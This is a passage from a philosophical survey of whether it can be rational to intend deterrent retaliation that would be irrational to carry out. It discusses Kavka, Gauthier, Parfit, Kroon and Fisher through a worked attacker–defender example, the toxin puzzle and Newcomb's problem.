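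Each case is a counterexample to a different restricted version of the Inheritance Principle. Darwall's restriction to fully rational agents who follow a principle excludes the drugged man, but not the islander, who is sane and had good reason to adopt his principle. Someone could instead require that the disposition still benefit its holder at the time of the act. This excludes the islander's refusal, which will kill him, but not the drugged man's burning of the manuscripts, because the drug is still protecting the family from the robber. Imposing both restrictions would exclude both cases, but the principle would then no longer support retaliation, because the retaliatory disposition stops being beneficial once the attack has come.

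### When it is right to intend a wrong

Kavka had already reached a similar conclusion about morality in 1978. He described what he called a Special Deterrent Situation, in which an agent reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. It can probably prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence only by intending to harm innocent people if the offence occurs.
2. This intention would very likely prevent the offence.
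3. Both harms are very large, and the threatened harm is smaller than the harm of the offence or about equal to it.
4. If the offence occurred anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

Kavka also assumes that when people face enormous harm and serious injustice, one should do whatever has the best expected consequences, provided that this carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. He included the proviso so that people who think certain acts are always wrong could also accept the assumption. In a Special Deterrent Situation, forming the intention will probably prevent a disaster, and the agent will probably never have to act on it, so it is right to form the intention even though it would be wrong to fulfil it.

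This contradicts what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which holds that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. The principle is hard to give up. If a man is about to murder his neighbour but the neighbour dies of a heart attack first, we think the man is just as bad as a murderer. A man who intends to kill his neighbour only if insulted again deserves no credit when no insult comes.

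Kavka answers that the principle judges an intention only by the act it aims at, and so ignores the intention's autonomous effects. These matter most for a deterrent intention, which is meant to prevent the circumstances in which the agent would carry it out. People normally intend to do something because they want to do it or want its results, but someone who forms a deterrent intention wants to have the intention itself and may have no desire to carry it out.

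Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, defends this conclusion against several critics. James Sterba compared the deterring agent to a gunman who sincerely threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money. The gunman expects the threat to work, but he is still wrong to make it. Kavka replies that this example leaves out what justifies the intention in his cases. If you had stolen the money from him, and he needed it for an emergency operation to save his child's life, it would no longer be clear that the gunman was wrong to form the intention.

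Dworkin drew a finer distinction between two imaginary defences against missiles. One can only send missiles back to where they came from, and may kill civilians who live nearby. The other can send them anywhere, and its owner aims them at cities to deter an attack. Dworkin accepted the first defence. He rejected the second, along with the intention to retaliate, because both use the danger to civilians as a means of deterrence. Kavka agrees that this difference may affect what we think of the people who deploy the systems, but he thinks either system could be permissible if the danger is very unlikely to lead to harm and the expected benefits are large enough.

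Kavka argues that a rational and morally good agent cannot form the intention to retaliate, because she recognizes conclusive reasons against retaliating and her intentions follow her reasons. To do what is right, she may therefore have to corrupt herself, for instance through a re-education programme that makes her care more about revenge than about innocent lives. Conversely, someone who is already vengeful may be wrong to reform.

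Thomas Nagel argued that the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity is incoherent, because a person who acts justifiably keeps her integrity. Kavka replies that this would be true if people could lose their virtue only by acting wrongly, but a person can also do something right that she expects to make her worse later.

The moral conflict and the conflict about rationality do not always arise together. Kavka imagines an agent who wants revenge on an attacker and does not care about the innocent people whom retaliation would also kill. Retaliation would be wrong, but it might serve this agent's ends. In the running example, the defender's own preferences count against retaliation, so the conflict about rationality arises whether or not retaliation is wrong.

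### Accepting a policy and rejecting its acts

Gauthier objected that someone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis replies that his judgements are consistent because they are about two different acts. The defender should form the intention today but should not retaliate tomorrow. However, if deterrence fails, the act that Lewis recommends may cause the one he condemns.

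In his reply, Lewis shows that the two judgements are consistent, but he does not address Gauthier's claim that the policy requires the acts, which Parfit denies. A successful deterrent policy does not require retaliation, because none takes place. Parfit sets this aside as a special feature of deterrence and considers policies that agents expect will lead them to act in ways that are bad for them. Someone who becomes trustworthy expects to keep some burdensome promises, and the man who takes the drug expects to behave madly. Parfit argues that even in these cases the benefit comes from the disposition, not from the acts. If the acts were necessary for the policy to succeed, and the policy was good for the agent, the acts could not be bad for the agent.

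The acts are therefore side effects of the policy. When a policy is justified despite its bad side effects, we can agree that those effects should occur, but only in the sense that things should be such that they occur. We need not welcome them, and we can still consistently believe that the acts are irrational.

The running example supports Parfit's distinction. If something is a means to an end, we cannot achieve the end in the same way without it. But a false belief that the defender was willing to retaliate would deter the attacker just as well, and the defender would be 4 points better off.

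Calling retaliation a side effect is still odd. A defender who intends to retaliate aims to do so if attacked, whereas a factory owner only tolerates pollution. A transparent defender also cannot make an attacker believe it will retaliate unless it is really willing to. Parfit's distinction correctly identifies the source of the benefit, but it does not explain how someone could sincerely intend an act while judging it irrational.

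Gauthier also objected that a rational agent assesses her plans as a whole, rather than judging each act separately by its likely effects. Kavka agrees that following plans can save effort and help people coordinate. But we also expect rational people to change their plans when a lot is at stake and they learn something important. After an attack, retaliation would do great harm, and the defender can no longer get the benefit for which it formed the intention to retaliate.

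Gauthier also objected that separate assessment gives us no unified judgement of the agent, who counts as rational in forming the intention and irrational in carrying it out. Kavka sees nothing incoherent in this, because people are often rational at one time and irrational at another. The case is unusual only in that the agent has rationally chosen to become less rational.

Lewis considers a harder case, in which we judge the agent at a single time. He imagines officers who have done the best they could to protect their country by forming an intention to retaliate, and who are now ready to massacre people purely for vengeance. Lewis describes them as a strange mixture of good and evil. He thinks we would need a simpler judgement only if there were a last judgement, at which the whole person had to go to heaven or hell.

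Lewis compares these officers to someone who accepts a bargain with the Devil, giving up his own soul to save seven others. His sacrifice is heroic, but he also becomes a genuinely damned soul who hates God. Lewis thinks Christians should dismiss the example because they believe the Devil has no power to buy and sell souls.

He dismisses the paradox of nuclear deterrence for a similar reason. After a large attack, a commander would not know how much of the country was left, or whether a counterattack might save it by destroying weapons the enemy had not yet fired. So nobody could knowingly face a choice between pure vengeance and restraint. A commander who intended to counterattack only when it was right would also be frightening enough to deter an enemy. Kavka is less confident about this, because a more limited threat might fail against some future leader willing to take greater risks.

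### Whether a rational agent can form the intention

The other main objection is that a defender who believes retaliation is irrational cannot intend to retaliate, and so cannot follow the advice to form the intention and then hold back. Parfit replies that people can sometimes acquire dispositions that they think it irrational to act on, as the man in Schelling's Case does. He accepts that this is often difficult and might be easier for someone who believed Gauthier's theory. But the defender would then have to acquire that belief, and it is hard to believe that pointless and suicidal retaliation is rational when the only ground for believing it is that the belief would be useful.

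Kavka agrees with Gauthier that an agent cannot intend pointless retaliation while remaining fully rational. He thinks that she could still try to make herself irrational in the way this intention requires.

Kavka's toxin puzzle raises the same problem without an attacker or a threat. A woman will receive a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make her very sick for a day. The people making the offer can tell whether she has the intention, and she can keep the money without drinking. By the afternoon, she will already have the money or have lost her chance of it. So she has an excellent reason to form the intention, but will have no reason to drink the toxin.

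Suppose she forms the intention and puts the money in the bank. Kavka thinks drinking the toxin would then clearly be irrational. It can therefore be rational to form an intention and irrational to carry it out, and he sees no reason to make an exception for threats. This is his main argument against Gauthier, and it does not depend on intuitions about war or revenge. The woman also expects to perform the harmful act, whereas a defender hopes never to have to retaliate.

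The puzzle also creates a difficulty for Kavka. If the woman knows she will have no reason to drink the toxin, she may be unable to intend to drink it, however much she wants the money. Lewis cites Kavka's original 1983 article when discussing this kind of difficulty, and Michael Bratman, a philosopher who studies intentions and plans, also denies that a rational person could form the intention. A defender of Gauthier could then say the puzzle does not combine a rational intention with an irrational act, because a rational person who thinks it irrational to drink never forms the intention.

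Kavka's argument therefore works only if the woman has some way of acquiring the intention. Hypnosis might be enough. The million dollars would make it rational for her to undergo hypnosis, but would not make it rational for her to drink the toxin afterwards.

Lewis considers another argument in Gauthier's favour. To give yourself an intention, you would have to give yourself a desire that would motivate you to fulfil it. Fulfilling the intention would then satisfy that desire, so the act would be instrumentally rational. Lewis replies that the act would be rational only in a minimal sense. If the new desire does not fit rationally with your other desires, acting on it satisfies one desire but does not serve your desires as a whole.

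### Kroon on anger and fragile rationality

In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon (1996) agrees with Kavka that it can be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to retaliate. But he denies that a defender must become less than fully rational to form this intention.

Kroon rejects the argument that rational agents are disposed to act rationally and so cannot also be disposed to retaliate pointlessly. He points out that a disposition does not have to show itself in every possible circumstance. A glass can be fragile even if some unusual situation would change its chemistry and prevent it from shattering. Similarly, a person can be fully rational even though she would act irrationally if she had Alzheimer's disease.

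Someone might object that the defender, unlike a person with a disease, deliberately arranges to act irrationally. Kroon replies with the example of Smith, who would become psychotic if a certain event happened to her. Her enemies know this and don't bring the event about because they fear what she would do. Smith could have treatment to remove this tendency, but she refuses it because the tendency protects her. Kroon thinks her refusal doesn't make her less rational. But he accepts that Smith doesn't intend her psychotic behaviour, so the example doesn't show that a rational agent can intend to retaliate.

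He finds another argument much more plausible. To form a conditional intention, an agent imagines that the condition has been met and decides what to do, using the beliefs and desires she has now. A rational defender who imagines an attack will see that retaliation would only add to the misery, so she cannot sincerely decide to retaliate.

Kroon answers that this argument ignores the defender's emotions. When she imagines an attack on everything she cares about, after all she has done to prevent it, she becomes angry. Within the imagined situation, she cares more about revenge than about her own interests, and she decides to retaliate even though she knows it would be irrational. Unlike Smith's psychosis, this decision comes from her own commitments, so she can recognize it as hers.

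She and her opponents also realize that she might really act on her anger after an attack. This fragility in her rationality makes her threat credible. She therefore keeps the weapons she would need and avoids long reviews or delays that would make retaliation too difficult.

Kroon acknowledges that people often misjudge how they would behave in a situation they have only imagined. He thinks anger is a better guide when the imagined attack is on the defender herself than when it is on an ally, and that this difference was always a problem for the American attempt to deter a nuclear attack on Western Europe.

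He also accepts that whether a defender is fully rational can depend on luck. If her threat fails to deter an attack and she retaliates, she is not fully rational, while another defender with the same motives whose threat succeeded remains so. A defender who remains rational when attacked will not retaliate, so deterrence depends on how likely the attacker thinks she is to act irrationally.

The defender gains less from being fragile the more likely she is to remain rational during an attack. In the running example, suppose again that the chance of attack falls linearly as the probability of retaliation rises. If her anger would prevail in one case out of four, her expected utility is 66.75, only slightly more than the 64 she would get from open restraint. If it would prevail in four cases out of five, her expected utility is 81.6.

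Kroon's argument does not help with the toxin puzzle, because imagining that one has been paid a million dollars does not provoke a desire to be sick. He does think a rational person can sometimes form an intention without much reason for the act, such as to do twenty push-ups a day just to show resolve. But the person in his example has no strong reasons to avoid doing push-ups. If critics deny that the angry defender has a rational intention, Kroon replies that she can still make a serious and effective threat, and that this is enough for deterrence.

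### What the defender should do, and what this costs

If we judge acts and dispositions separately, the running example contains no contradiction. Before an attack, the defender should want the disposition to retaliate, and should acquire it if the benefits of having it outweigh the burdens of acquiring it. After an attack, the defender should not retaliate, and the fact that it was rational to acquire the disposition doesn't change this.

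A transparent defender may do much worse by accepting this view, because the attacker can see that the defender considers retaliation irrational. Unless something else would make the defender retaliate, the defender can expect only the 64 points of open restraint, compared with 90 for one who believed Gauthier's theory and would act on it.

The defender might recover some of the difference in other ways. Kavka mentions handing control of the retaliation to a machine, or to people known to be eager for revenge. The defender could also try to change its own motives. Suppose it finds a method that works half the time, and the attacker can see whether it has worked. The defender's expected utility would be 77, minus any utility it loses by using the method, so the method would be worth using only if that loss were less than 13 points.

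The standard theory implies that being rational can be a curse, which Gauthier regards as an unwelcome consequence. Kavka replies that this may be regrettable but is no reason to change our idea of rationality. He imagines an eccentric billionaire who gives fortunes to everyone with a particular irrational trait. Like the demon in Chappell's example, the billionaire would make the trait worth having but no less irrational.

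Parfit makes a similar point about beliefs. Gauthier admits that if someone rewarded bad reasoning, being good at reasoning could make us worse off, and he claims that no theory could avoid this. Parfit answers that a theory could avoid it by defining good reasoning as whatever reasoning is in our interests. But this would not improve the theory, because crazy reasoning does not become rational when it benefits us.

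A more serious difficulty is that a transparent defender cannot do everything the standard theory counts as rational. If it could easily acquire the retaliatory disposition but does not, it fails to maximize its expected utility. If it acquires the disposition and is attacked, it will act irrationally. Parfit accepts this and thinks the defender should do the best it can, which is to acquire the disposition. In the example, the defender then has a one-in-ten chance of being attacked and acting irrationally.

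The advice to hold back is therefore of little use. A defender with a strong enough disposition will retaliate even if it agrees with Parfit that retaliation is irrational. The advice can help only a defender that has a last-minute change of heart no attacker could foresee.

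## Ranking dispositions by time

Someone who cannot believe that a rational disposition produces irrational acts can also avoid the contradiction by keeping the connection between dispositions and acts but holding that only one assessment of the disposition counts. The retaliatory disposition was better before the attack, and the restraining disposition is better now. If we knew which time mattered, we would know which disposition should govern the defender's act.

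### Three levels of commitment

Gauthier changed his mind about which time matters. Parfit distinguishes three rules, two that Gauthier held at different times and one that he could adopt instead:

- (A) It is rational to act on a disposition if we acquired it because we reasonably believed that this would make our lives go better.
- (B) It is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that acquiring it did make our lives go better.
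- (C) It is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that having it is making our lives go better.

Gauthier described three levels of commitment to a disposition in "Rationality and the Rational Aim", his contribution to a 1997 book about Parfit's work. Rule (A) corresponds to the third and strongest level, at which someone acts on a disposition even after learning that it was a mistake to acquire it, provided that the mistake was reasonable. Rule (B) corresponds to the second level, at which she acts on it only while she can still believe that she gained by acquiring it. Rule (C) corresponds to the first and weakest level, at which she acts on it only while having it still benefits her.

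At the second level, Gauthier required "past and prospective adherence" to the disposition to be maximally beneficial. Parfit takes this to mean that acquiring the disposition was beneficial over the person's life as a whole, so that past gains can outweigh future losses. He does not take it to mean that the disposition must have been beneficial so far and must also be beneficial from now on, because then the second level would not differ from the first.

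At the first level, Parfit takes "adherence" to mean having the disposition, since Gauthier agrees that acting on it may leave the agent worse off. He also takes it to mean having the disposition now. If it meant keeping the disposition permanently, the rule would not cover dispositions that are worth having only for a while.

As stated, each rule gives only a sufficient condition for an act to be rational. To conclude that the defender should not act on an outdated disposition, we have to read "if" as "if and only if", which is how Gauthier connected acts with dispositions in *Morals by Agreement*.

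### One attack, then two

Suppose first that the defender acquires the retaliatory disposition and an attacker strikes anyway. Under (A), the defender should retaliate, because it could reasonably expect 90 with the disposition and only 64 without it. Under (B), we compare what the defender gets with what it would have got if it had never acquired the disposition. An attacker willing to risk retaliation would presumably have attacked a restraining defender too, leaving it with 40. A defender who retaliates gets 0, so acquiring the disposition did not make it better off, and (B) does not support retaliation. Neither does (C), because the defender now does 40 points worse with the disposition than without it.

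Rules (B) and (C) can disagree only if the disposition did some good before it failed. Suppose the defender faces a possible attack in each of two years, and we can add the two years' utilities. In year one, the retaliatory disposition deters an attack that would otherwise have come. In year two, deterrence fails. If the defender then retaliates, its total is 100 + 0 = 100. If it had never had the disposition, both attacks would have come, and its total would have been 40 + 40 = 80. If it has the disposition but holds back in year two, its total is 100 + 40 = 140.

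| Rule | After a single attack | After the attack in year two |
|---|---|---|
| (A) | 90 against 64: retaliate | 180 against 128: retaliate |
| (B) | 0 against 40: hold back | 100 against 80: retaliate |
| (C) | 0 against 40: hold back | 0 against 40: hold back |

If the original chances of attack applied in each year, the defender could have expected 180 from two years with the disposition and 128 from two years without it.

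Rule (B) still supports retaliation in year two because the disposition leaves the defender 20 points better off overall, even if the defender retaliates. This comparison leaves out the total of 140. Gauthier could explain why, since a transparent defender who planned to hold back would not have deterred the attack in year one. But by year two, the defender already has the 100 points from year one, and its choice affects only whether it adds 0 or 40.

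Rule (B) lets a benefit that we cannot lose influence a decision. This resembles the sunk-cost reasoning that economists warn against. Deterring the first attack saved the defender 60 points, so (B) supports any later retaliation that loses the defender fewer than 60, even if the retaliation achieves nothing.

Gauthier accepts something close to this in *Assure and Threaten*. One of his examples is a firm with a policy of retaliating whenever its competitors cut prices. In a particular case, retaliation may cost the firm more than it gains, even counting the effects on its reputation. Gauthier thinks retaliation can still be rational if the firm does better overall with the policy than without it.

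He also makes an exception for "apocalyptic" threats, which would bring utter disaster on the person who carried them out. No benefits from earlier threats could outweigh that disaster, so carrying out such a threat would be irrational. He concludes that a rational agent could not sincerely make one, even if it would very probably succeed. In the two-year example, if the defender lost 200 points by retaliating, the loss would exceed the 60 points it had saved, so (B) would not support retaliation.

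Rule (B) is also harder to apply than in the example, because a defender rarely knows whether its disposition prevented an attack. If year one was peaceful, perhaps nobody was going to attack. Let *r* be the probability that an attack would have come in year one without the disposition. Without the disposition, the defender could have expected 100 − 60*r* in year one and would have got 40 in year two, for a total of 140 − 60*r*. This is less than 100 only if *r* is greater than two-thirds. If the defender uses the original estimate of 0.6, the total is 104, and (B) no longer supports retaliation. Two defenders with the same history could therefore have different reasons to retaliate if they estimate *r* differently.

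A defender that would retaliate only when (B) supported it also faces a problem in year one, when the disposition has not yet saved anything. If it retaliated then, it could expect at most 0 + 90 = 90 over the two years, compared with 40 + 64 = 104 if it had never had the disposition. (B) would therefore not support retaliating, so a transparent defender would fail to deter the first attack and would never get the benefit that was supposed to justify retaliating later. A longer future might provide enough expected benefit to solve this problem. Otherwise, the defender needs a disposition to retaliate whether or not (B) supports it.

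### The later versions of Your Fatal Threat

The desert-island case of the bomb and the coconut began as an objection to (A), and Gauthier moved to (B) to avoid it. When the bomber makes the fatal threat, the islander learns that acquiring his disposition did not make his life go better. According to (B), he no longer has to act on that disposition.

Parfit then changes the islander's past. Suppose the islander knows that he would have died some time ago if he had not learned to ignore threats, perhaps by obeying a fatal order. Becoming a threat-ignorer therefore did make his life go better, even though the disposition is about to kill him. Rule (B) now implies that he should refuse the coconut.

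Parfit admits that loyalty to a past commitment has some appeal in the case of promises. Someone who has gained a lot from being trustworthy may think it rational to stay trustworthy when it becomes a burden. But Parfit sees no reason for the islander to keep ignoring threats when doing so would get him killed, merely because it once saved his life.

A supporter of (B) might reply that death would hardly be a loss if the alternative was to become the bomber's slave. Parfit answers this by supposing that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so the islander will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. Parfit argues that it would now be rational for the islander to try to lose his disposition, and irrational to keep it if he could lose it. Parfit concludes that acting on it can no longer be rational.

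We might question this last step, because it can be rational to act on a disposition that it is irrational to keep. Suppose someone would be better off if she became trustworthy, but she irrationally remains prudent, which in Parfit's sense means always trying to do what is best for herself. It might still be rational for her to act prudently, because each prudent act would be better for her. Parfit answers that this explanation does not apply to the islander. Refusing the coconut is disastrous for him, so only the rationality of his disposition could make the refusal rational. If it is irrational to keep the disposition, the refusal is irrational too.

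The original version therefore counts against (A), and the version with the past rescue and the landing party counts against (B). Rule (C) gives a better answer in both versions, because the islander's disposition stops benefiting him when the bomber makes the threat.

Rule (C) is still vulnerable to Schelling's Case. While the robber is in the house, the man benefits from his drug-induced insanity, so (C) implies that it is rational for him to burn the manuscripts he wants to preserve. Gauthier's verdict seems to rely on (C). He called the man's insanity the rational disposition for the situation, but it is rational only as a temporary one. If the man had to choose a disposition for the rest of his life, he would do better to stay sane and give the robber the gold.

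### Why the latest assessment might count

These cases give us reason to doubt (A) and (B), but they do not explain why a later assessment should override an earlier one. MacIntosh considers the reply that the defender should follow a plan it rationally made while the choice between retaliating and holding back was still in the future. He points out that this choice is still in the future just after the attack. The defender can make a new plan then, and the best one is to hold back.

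MacIntosh finds no principled reason for the defender to follow the older plan. The restraining disposition maximizes utility when the defender acts. It is also the closest in time to the act, and is otherwise the kind of intention we would normally expect to guide it.

The later comparison is a better guide because it includes only outcomes that the defender can still bring about. In year two, the defender cannot choose to have faced a lower chance of attack. Being closer in time to the act would not be a strong reason by itself to prefer the later comparison, since a decision made in panic can also come just before an act.

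Gauthier could object that the defender already accounted for the risk of failure when it adopted the disposition, so reconsidering after an attack counts that risk twice. MacIntosh replies that the situation has changed. When the defender adopted the disposition, the disposition might have deterred an attack or led to retaliation. After the attack, deterrence has failed, and the harm of retaliation is certain unless the defender changes its mind.

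This reply does not satisfy someone who agrees with Dean that a policy cannot become the wrong one merely because the situation it was meant for arises. The defender always knew that deterrence might fail and what it would then have to do. Gauthier once held a similar view, that a person deciding whether to carry out a threat need only check whether it was rational to make it. He gave it up because he came to think that a person learns something new when her threat fails, even if she expected it to fail. A threat that will probably fail can be worth making if success would bring a large benefit and failure only a small loss. But she made the threat believing it was the best thing she could do, and she now knows that she would have been better off not making it.

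Dean could answer that she has learned only that a reasonable gamble lost, and that losing does not make it a mistake. This is true of her decision to make the threat, but she has yet to decide whether to carry it out. She can regard the threat as a good gamble and still use what she has learned to make that decision.

Gauthier concluded that no account of reasons could guarantee that a person who follows it will do best as judged from every point in time. Someone who lets her earlier plans decide can make an apocalyptic threat, but if it fails, she has to carry on with a plan she knows is leading to disaster. Someone who won't carry out such a threat cannot sincerely make it, so she loses its protection. Gauthier did not conclude that only the latest assessment counts, since a person who always reconsidered could not give sincere assurances.

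### What (C) costs

When Gauthier moved from (A) to (B), he gave up very little of his defence of morality. According to (A), it is rational to keep our agreements if we could reasonably expect to gain by becoming trustworthy. (B) adds the condition that we have not learned that this expectation was wrong. Parfit thinks that most of the moral constraints Gauthier wanted to defend would meet this condition.

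Moving to (C) would give Gauthier much more to prove. He compared only permanent dispositions, and thought it enough to show that trustworthiness makes our lives go better on the whole. Under (C), he would have to show that we benefit from being trustworthy at the moment when we keep an agreement. Parfit thinks Gauthier shows, at most, that we benefit from it when we are negotiating one.

(B) and (C) differ in the disarmament example, where peace is worth 70, war 30, and exploiting a disarmed neighbour 100. Suppose two neighbours agree to disarm, and one disarms first because she can see that the other is trustworthy. The other can now keep the agreement and get 70, or keep his weapons and get 100. Under (B), he should disarm, because being trustworthy has brought him 70 when he would otherwise have got 30. Under (C), he should not, because he would now get 30 points more by losing that disposition,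 if only for long enough to break the agreement.

He may still have reason to keep it if he is negotiating another agreement at the same time. Suppose a second neighbour, who can also read his character, is about to decide whether to make the same bargain with him. If he stays trustworthy, he gets 70 from each agreement, for a total of 140. If he becomes untrustworthy, he gets 100 from the first neighbour but only 30 from the second, for a total of 130. Rule (C) then supports keeping the first agreement. Parfit allows that Gauthier's argument may succeed when agreements overlap in this way, but many do not. People can sometimes break a promise quickly and secretly, when nobody else is deciding whether to trust them.

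Gauthier might reply that we never have good reason to believe that we could break a promise without anyone finding out. Parfit answers that this reply would abandon what was new in Gauthier's theory, because it would return to the ancient claim that honesty is always the best policy. Gauthier set out to show that it is rational to keep promises even when honesty is not the best policy.

(C) harms the person who follows it as well as her partners. If others can see that she would break an agreement once they had done their part, nobody will go first. Rule (B) gives an attractive answer about promises but requires the islander to die, while (C) saves him but permits him to cheat anyone who does their part first. Gauthier later proposed a test meant to treat assurances and threats differently.

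MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, considers whether Gauthier could avoid this result by assuming that people acquire trustworthiness permanently. On this interpretation, choosing to become trustworthy is the last choice a person makes by the standard theory. MacIntosh asks what would justify keeping the disposition once it has persuaded a partner to cooperate. When people acquire the disposition, they have a good reason to want it to be permanent, since a disposition they could abandon would reassure nobody. But this does not show that they would have no reason to abandon it later if they could.

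### A disposition to lose other dispositions

Arguing against (B), Parfit claims that it is rational for the islander to try to lose his disposition once the rescuers arrive. He defends this claim by appealing to the meta-disposition to lose one's other dispositions whenever they become disastrous. If having this meta-disposition is in the islander's interests, Gauthier's own theory counts acting on it as rational. Parfit cannot defend the claim by saying that losing the disposition would be best for the islander, because Gauthier denies that an act is rational simply because it has the best results.

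Gauthier could not easily refuse to consider meta-dispositions. Parfit points out that, on Gauthier's theory, it is not rational to acquire a disposition merely because it would benefit us. Acquiring a disposition is an act, and the theory counts acts as rational only when they come from advantageous dispositions. Gauthier might therefore need to say that people who acquire useful dispositions are acting on an advantageous meta-disposition.

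However, this meta-disposition would not work for a transparent defender, because an attacker who saw it would be no more deterred than by open restraint. The islander would have the same problem before the rescuers came. The bomber could threaten to blow them both up, which would make ignoring any threat disastrous, and the islander would be his slave again.

The defender might do better if the meta-disposition were harder to detect than the retaliatory disposition. Suppose the attacker always detects the retaliatory disposition but detects the meta-disposition only with probability *d*. The chance of attack is then 0.1 + 0.5*d*, and the defender gets 40 after any attack because it holds back. Its expected utility is 94 − 30*d*, which is more than 90 only if *d* is less than 2/15. The defender therefore benefits from being ready to drop its retaliatory disposition only if the attacker has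 less than about a 13% chance of detecting that readiness.

A narrower meta-disposition would avoid the problem. Suppose the islander is disposed to stop ignoring threats only once rescuers have landed. Until then, the bomber can see that threats are useless, and the islander stays free. After the landing, the bomber can force him to hand over a coconut but can't keep him as a slave. The islander can safely have this meta-disposition even if he is completely transparent, because the rescuers' arrival does not depend on whether he gives in to threats.

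Similarly, a defender could be disposed to lose the retaliatory disposition if attackers became much worse at reading the defender's resolve. In the earlier example, this change lowered the retaliatory disposition's value to 50, while the restraining disposition was still worth 64. Switching then would gain 14 points without making the defender any less frightening before the change.

Parfit's argument is therefore strongest in the case he introduced it for. Even if we assess dispositions in advance, as Gauthier originally did, the islander's best disposition would be one that ends when rescuers land. Gauthier's theory would then count handing over the coconut as rational. The argument does not show that a transparent defender should hold back after an attack, because a disposition to hold back then would not have been worth having in advance.

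### Dispositions that we cannot lose

Gauthier could respond to this drawback of (C) by denying that a trustworthy person can break her promises. He seems to say this in *Morals by Agreement* when he answers Hume's "sensible knave", who generally keeps his promises but takes advantage of every profitable exception. Gauthier writes that a person with the right disposition is "not able, given her disposition" to take advantage of these exceptions. If we ought to do only what we can do, it would be false that she ought to break her promise. It might then seem rational for her to act on her disposition.

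Parfit tests this reply on the islander. If the islander overcomes his disposition and hands over the coconut, Gauthier has to agree that this is rational. If the disposition is too strong for him to overcome, his death is just as pointless, and it would be strange if his inability to stop himself made his refusal rational. Gauthier's own move from (A) to (B) also counts against the reply, because in giving up (A) he accepted that it can be irrational to act on a disposition that someone rationally acquired, learned was a mistake, and cannot overcome.

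The reply also conflicts with Parfit's view that people could have acted otherwise, in the relevant sense, when nothing but their own desires or dispositions stopped them. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit applies this view to Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is to make her books as good as possible. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed, and believes this is irrational because it is bad for her.

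Kate nevertheless denies that she herself is irrational. A weaker desire would make her work boring and her life worse, so it would be irrational for her to change. After the attack in year two, the defender cannot make this argument, because losing the retaliatory disposition would leave it 40 points better off.

Parfit accepts that we could say a person who can suspend her trustworthiness for one occasion was never really trustworthy, but he thinks this would not help Gauthier. Other people decide whether to make agreements with her by how she appears to them. She can appear trustworthy, and sincerely intend to keep her promise, even if she later breaks it.

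Gauthier also sometimes defines a rational disposition as one that makes a person's life go at least as well as any other humanly possible disposition. This would make matters worse for him, because some people can seem trustworthy while remaining ready to cheat, and they would do better than people who are really trustworthy. Trustworthiness would then count as irrational even for someone who cannot deceive anybody. Parfit adds that this definition does not fit well with Gauthier's view that the best disposition depends on a person's circumstances, which surely include that person's abilities.

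MacIntosh considers the most extreme version, in which the defender turns its disposition into something like a doomsday machine inside its head. After an attack, the machine uses the defender's body to retaliate, whatever the defender then wants. A transparent defender gains a lot from this, because a disposition it would drop after an attack would deter no better than open restraint. But MacIntosh argues that whether the defender can revoke its disposition is a separate question from whether it would be rational to revoke it if it could, and that after an attack it clearly would be.

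He also doubts that the defender chooses to retaliate in such a case. He compares the defender to a man who puts a slow poison in someone's soup and then regrets it. There is no antidote, so he can only hold his victim's hand and apologize. He killed her freely, but he did not choose to kill her after she drank the soup. Likewise, the defender chose to install the machine, and that choice may well have been rational. But if it makes no choice after the attack, there is no later decision for the rationality of the earlier choice to justify.

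## Choosing the disposition from a point before the case begins

Rules (A) to (C) apply only to someone who already has the disposition, so a defender that had never thought about retaliation could not use them to decide what to do after an attack. Other theorists pick a single standpoint before the case begins and compare dispositions, strategies or policies from there. They hold that the agent should do what the best of them requires, whether or not she ever adopted it. On this approach, the comparison of 90 with 64 determines what the defender should do, and the later comparison of 0 with 40 does not change that.

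### Fisher's critical point

Much of this discussion concerns Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick presented in 1969 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). A person can take only a closed box, or both that box and a second one that always contains $1,000. A nearly perfect predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the person to take only that box, or left it empty if she expected the person to take both.

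Causal decision theory is the version of the standard theory that rates an act by what it would cause. Its followers hold the world fixed except for the act and its effects, as Topper (2020) explains in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*. The closed box already contains the million or it doesn't, so taking both boxes brings $1,000 more either way. Evidential decision theory treats the act as evidence about the world. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that it contains the million, so an evidential decision theorist takes only that box.

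The predictor resembles the attacker in the running example. Both respond to what they expect someone to do, and they respond before that person acts.

Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* develops a theory for cases like these. We first find the critical point, the last natural opportunity to shape the agent's dispositions before the choice in question. We then compare the dispositions the agent could have had from that point on by the results we would expect from each. An act is rational if the best disposition would produce it.

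In Newcomb's problem, the critical point comes before the person visits the predictor. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a person disposed to take one box can expect $990,000, and a person disposed to take both can expect $11,000. Taking one box is therefore rational. But on this theory, an act is not rational merely because it tends to accompany a good outcome. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. No disposition that people could acquire at the critical point would change their genes, so those who enjoy smoking should smoke.

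Fisher thinks Gauthier's 1985 and 1986 formulation of this kind of theory has important problems, and he offers his own as a more defensible replacement. Gauthier's definition of a rational disposition in *Morals by Agreement* does not specify when to compare dispositions, so the comparisons before and after the attack could both seem to count. The critical point at least removes this uncertainty.

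According to Fisher, intuitions about particular cases do not strongly favor either his theory or causal decision theory. He argues that his theory better serves the purposes for which people use the idea of rationality. If one of those purposes is to encourage useful habits, for instance, we might serve it better by praising acts that come from good dispositions. By Parfit's distinction, this would be only a practical reason to call such acts rational.

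### A long pause before retaliation

If everything in the running example happens quickly, the defender's last natural opportunity to shape its dispositions comes before the attacker decides whether to strike. The retaliatory disposition is then best, so Fisher's theory implies that the defender should retaliate.

Now suppose the defender needs a year to rebuild its forces before it can strike back. During that year it trains new officers, holds an election and reviews its standing orders. These are natural opportunities to shape its dispositions, so the critical point now comes after the attack. From that point, the retaliatory disposition yields 0 and the restraining one yields 40, so the defender should hold back.

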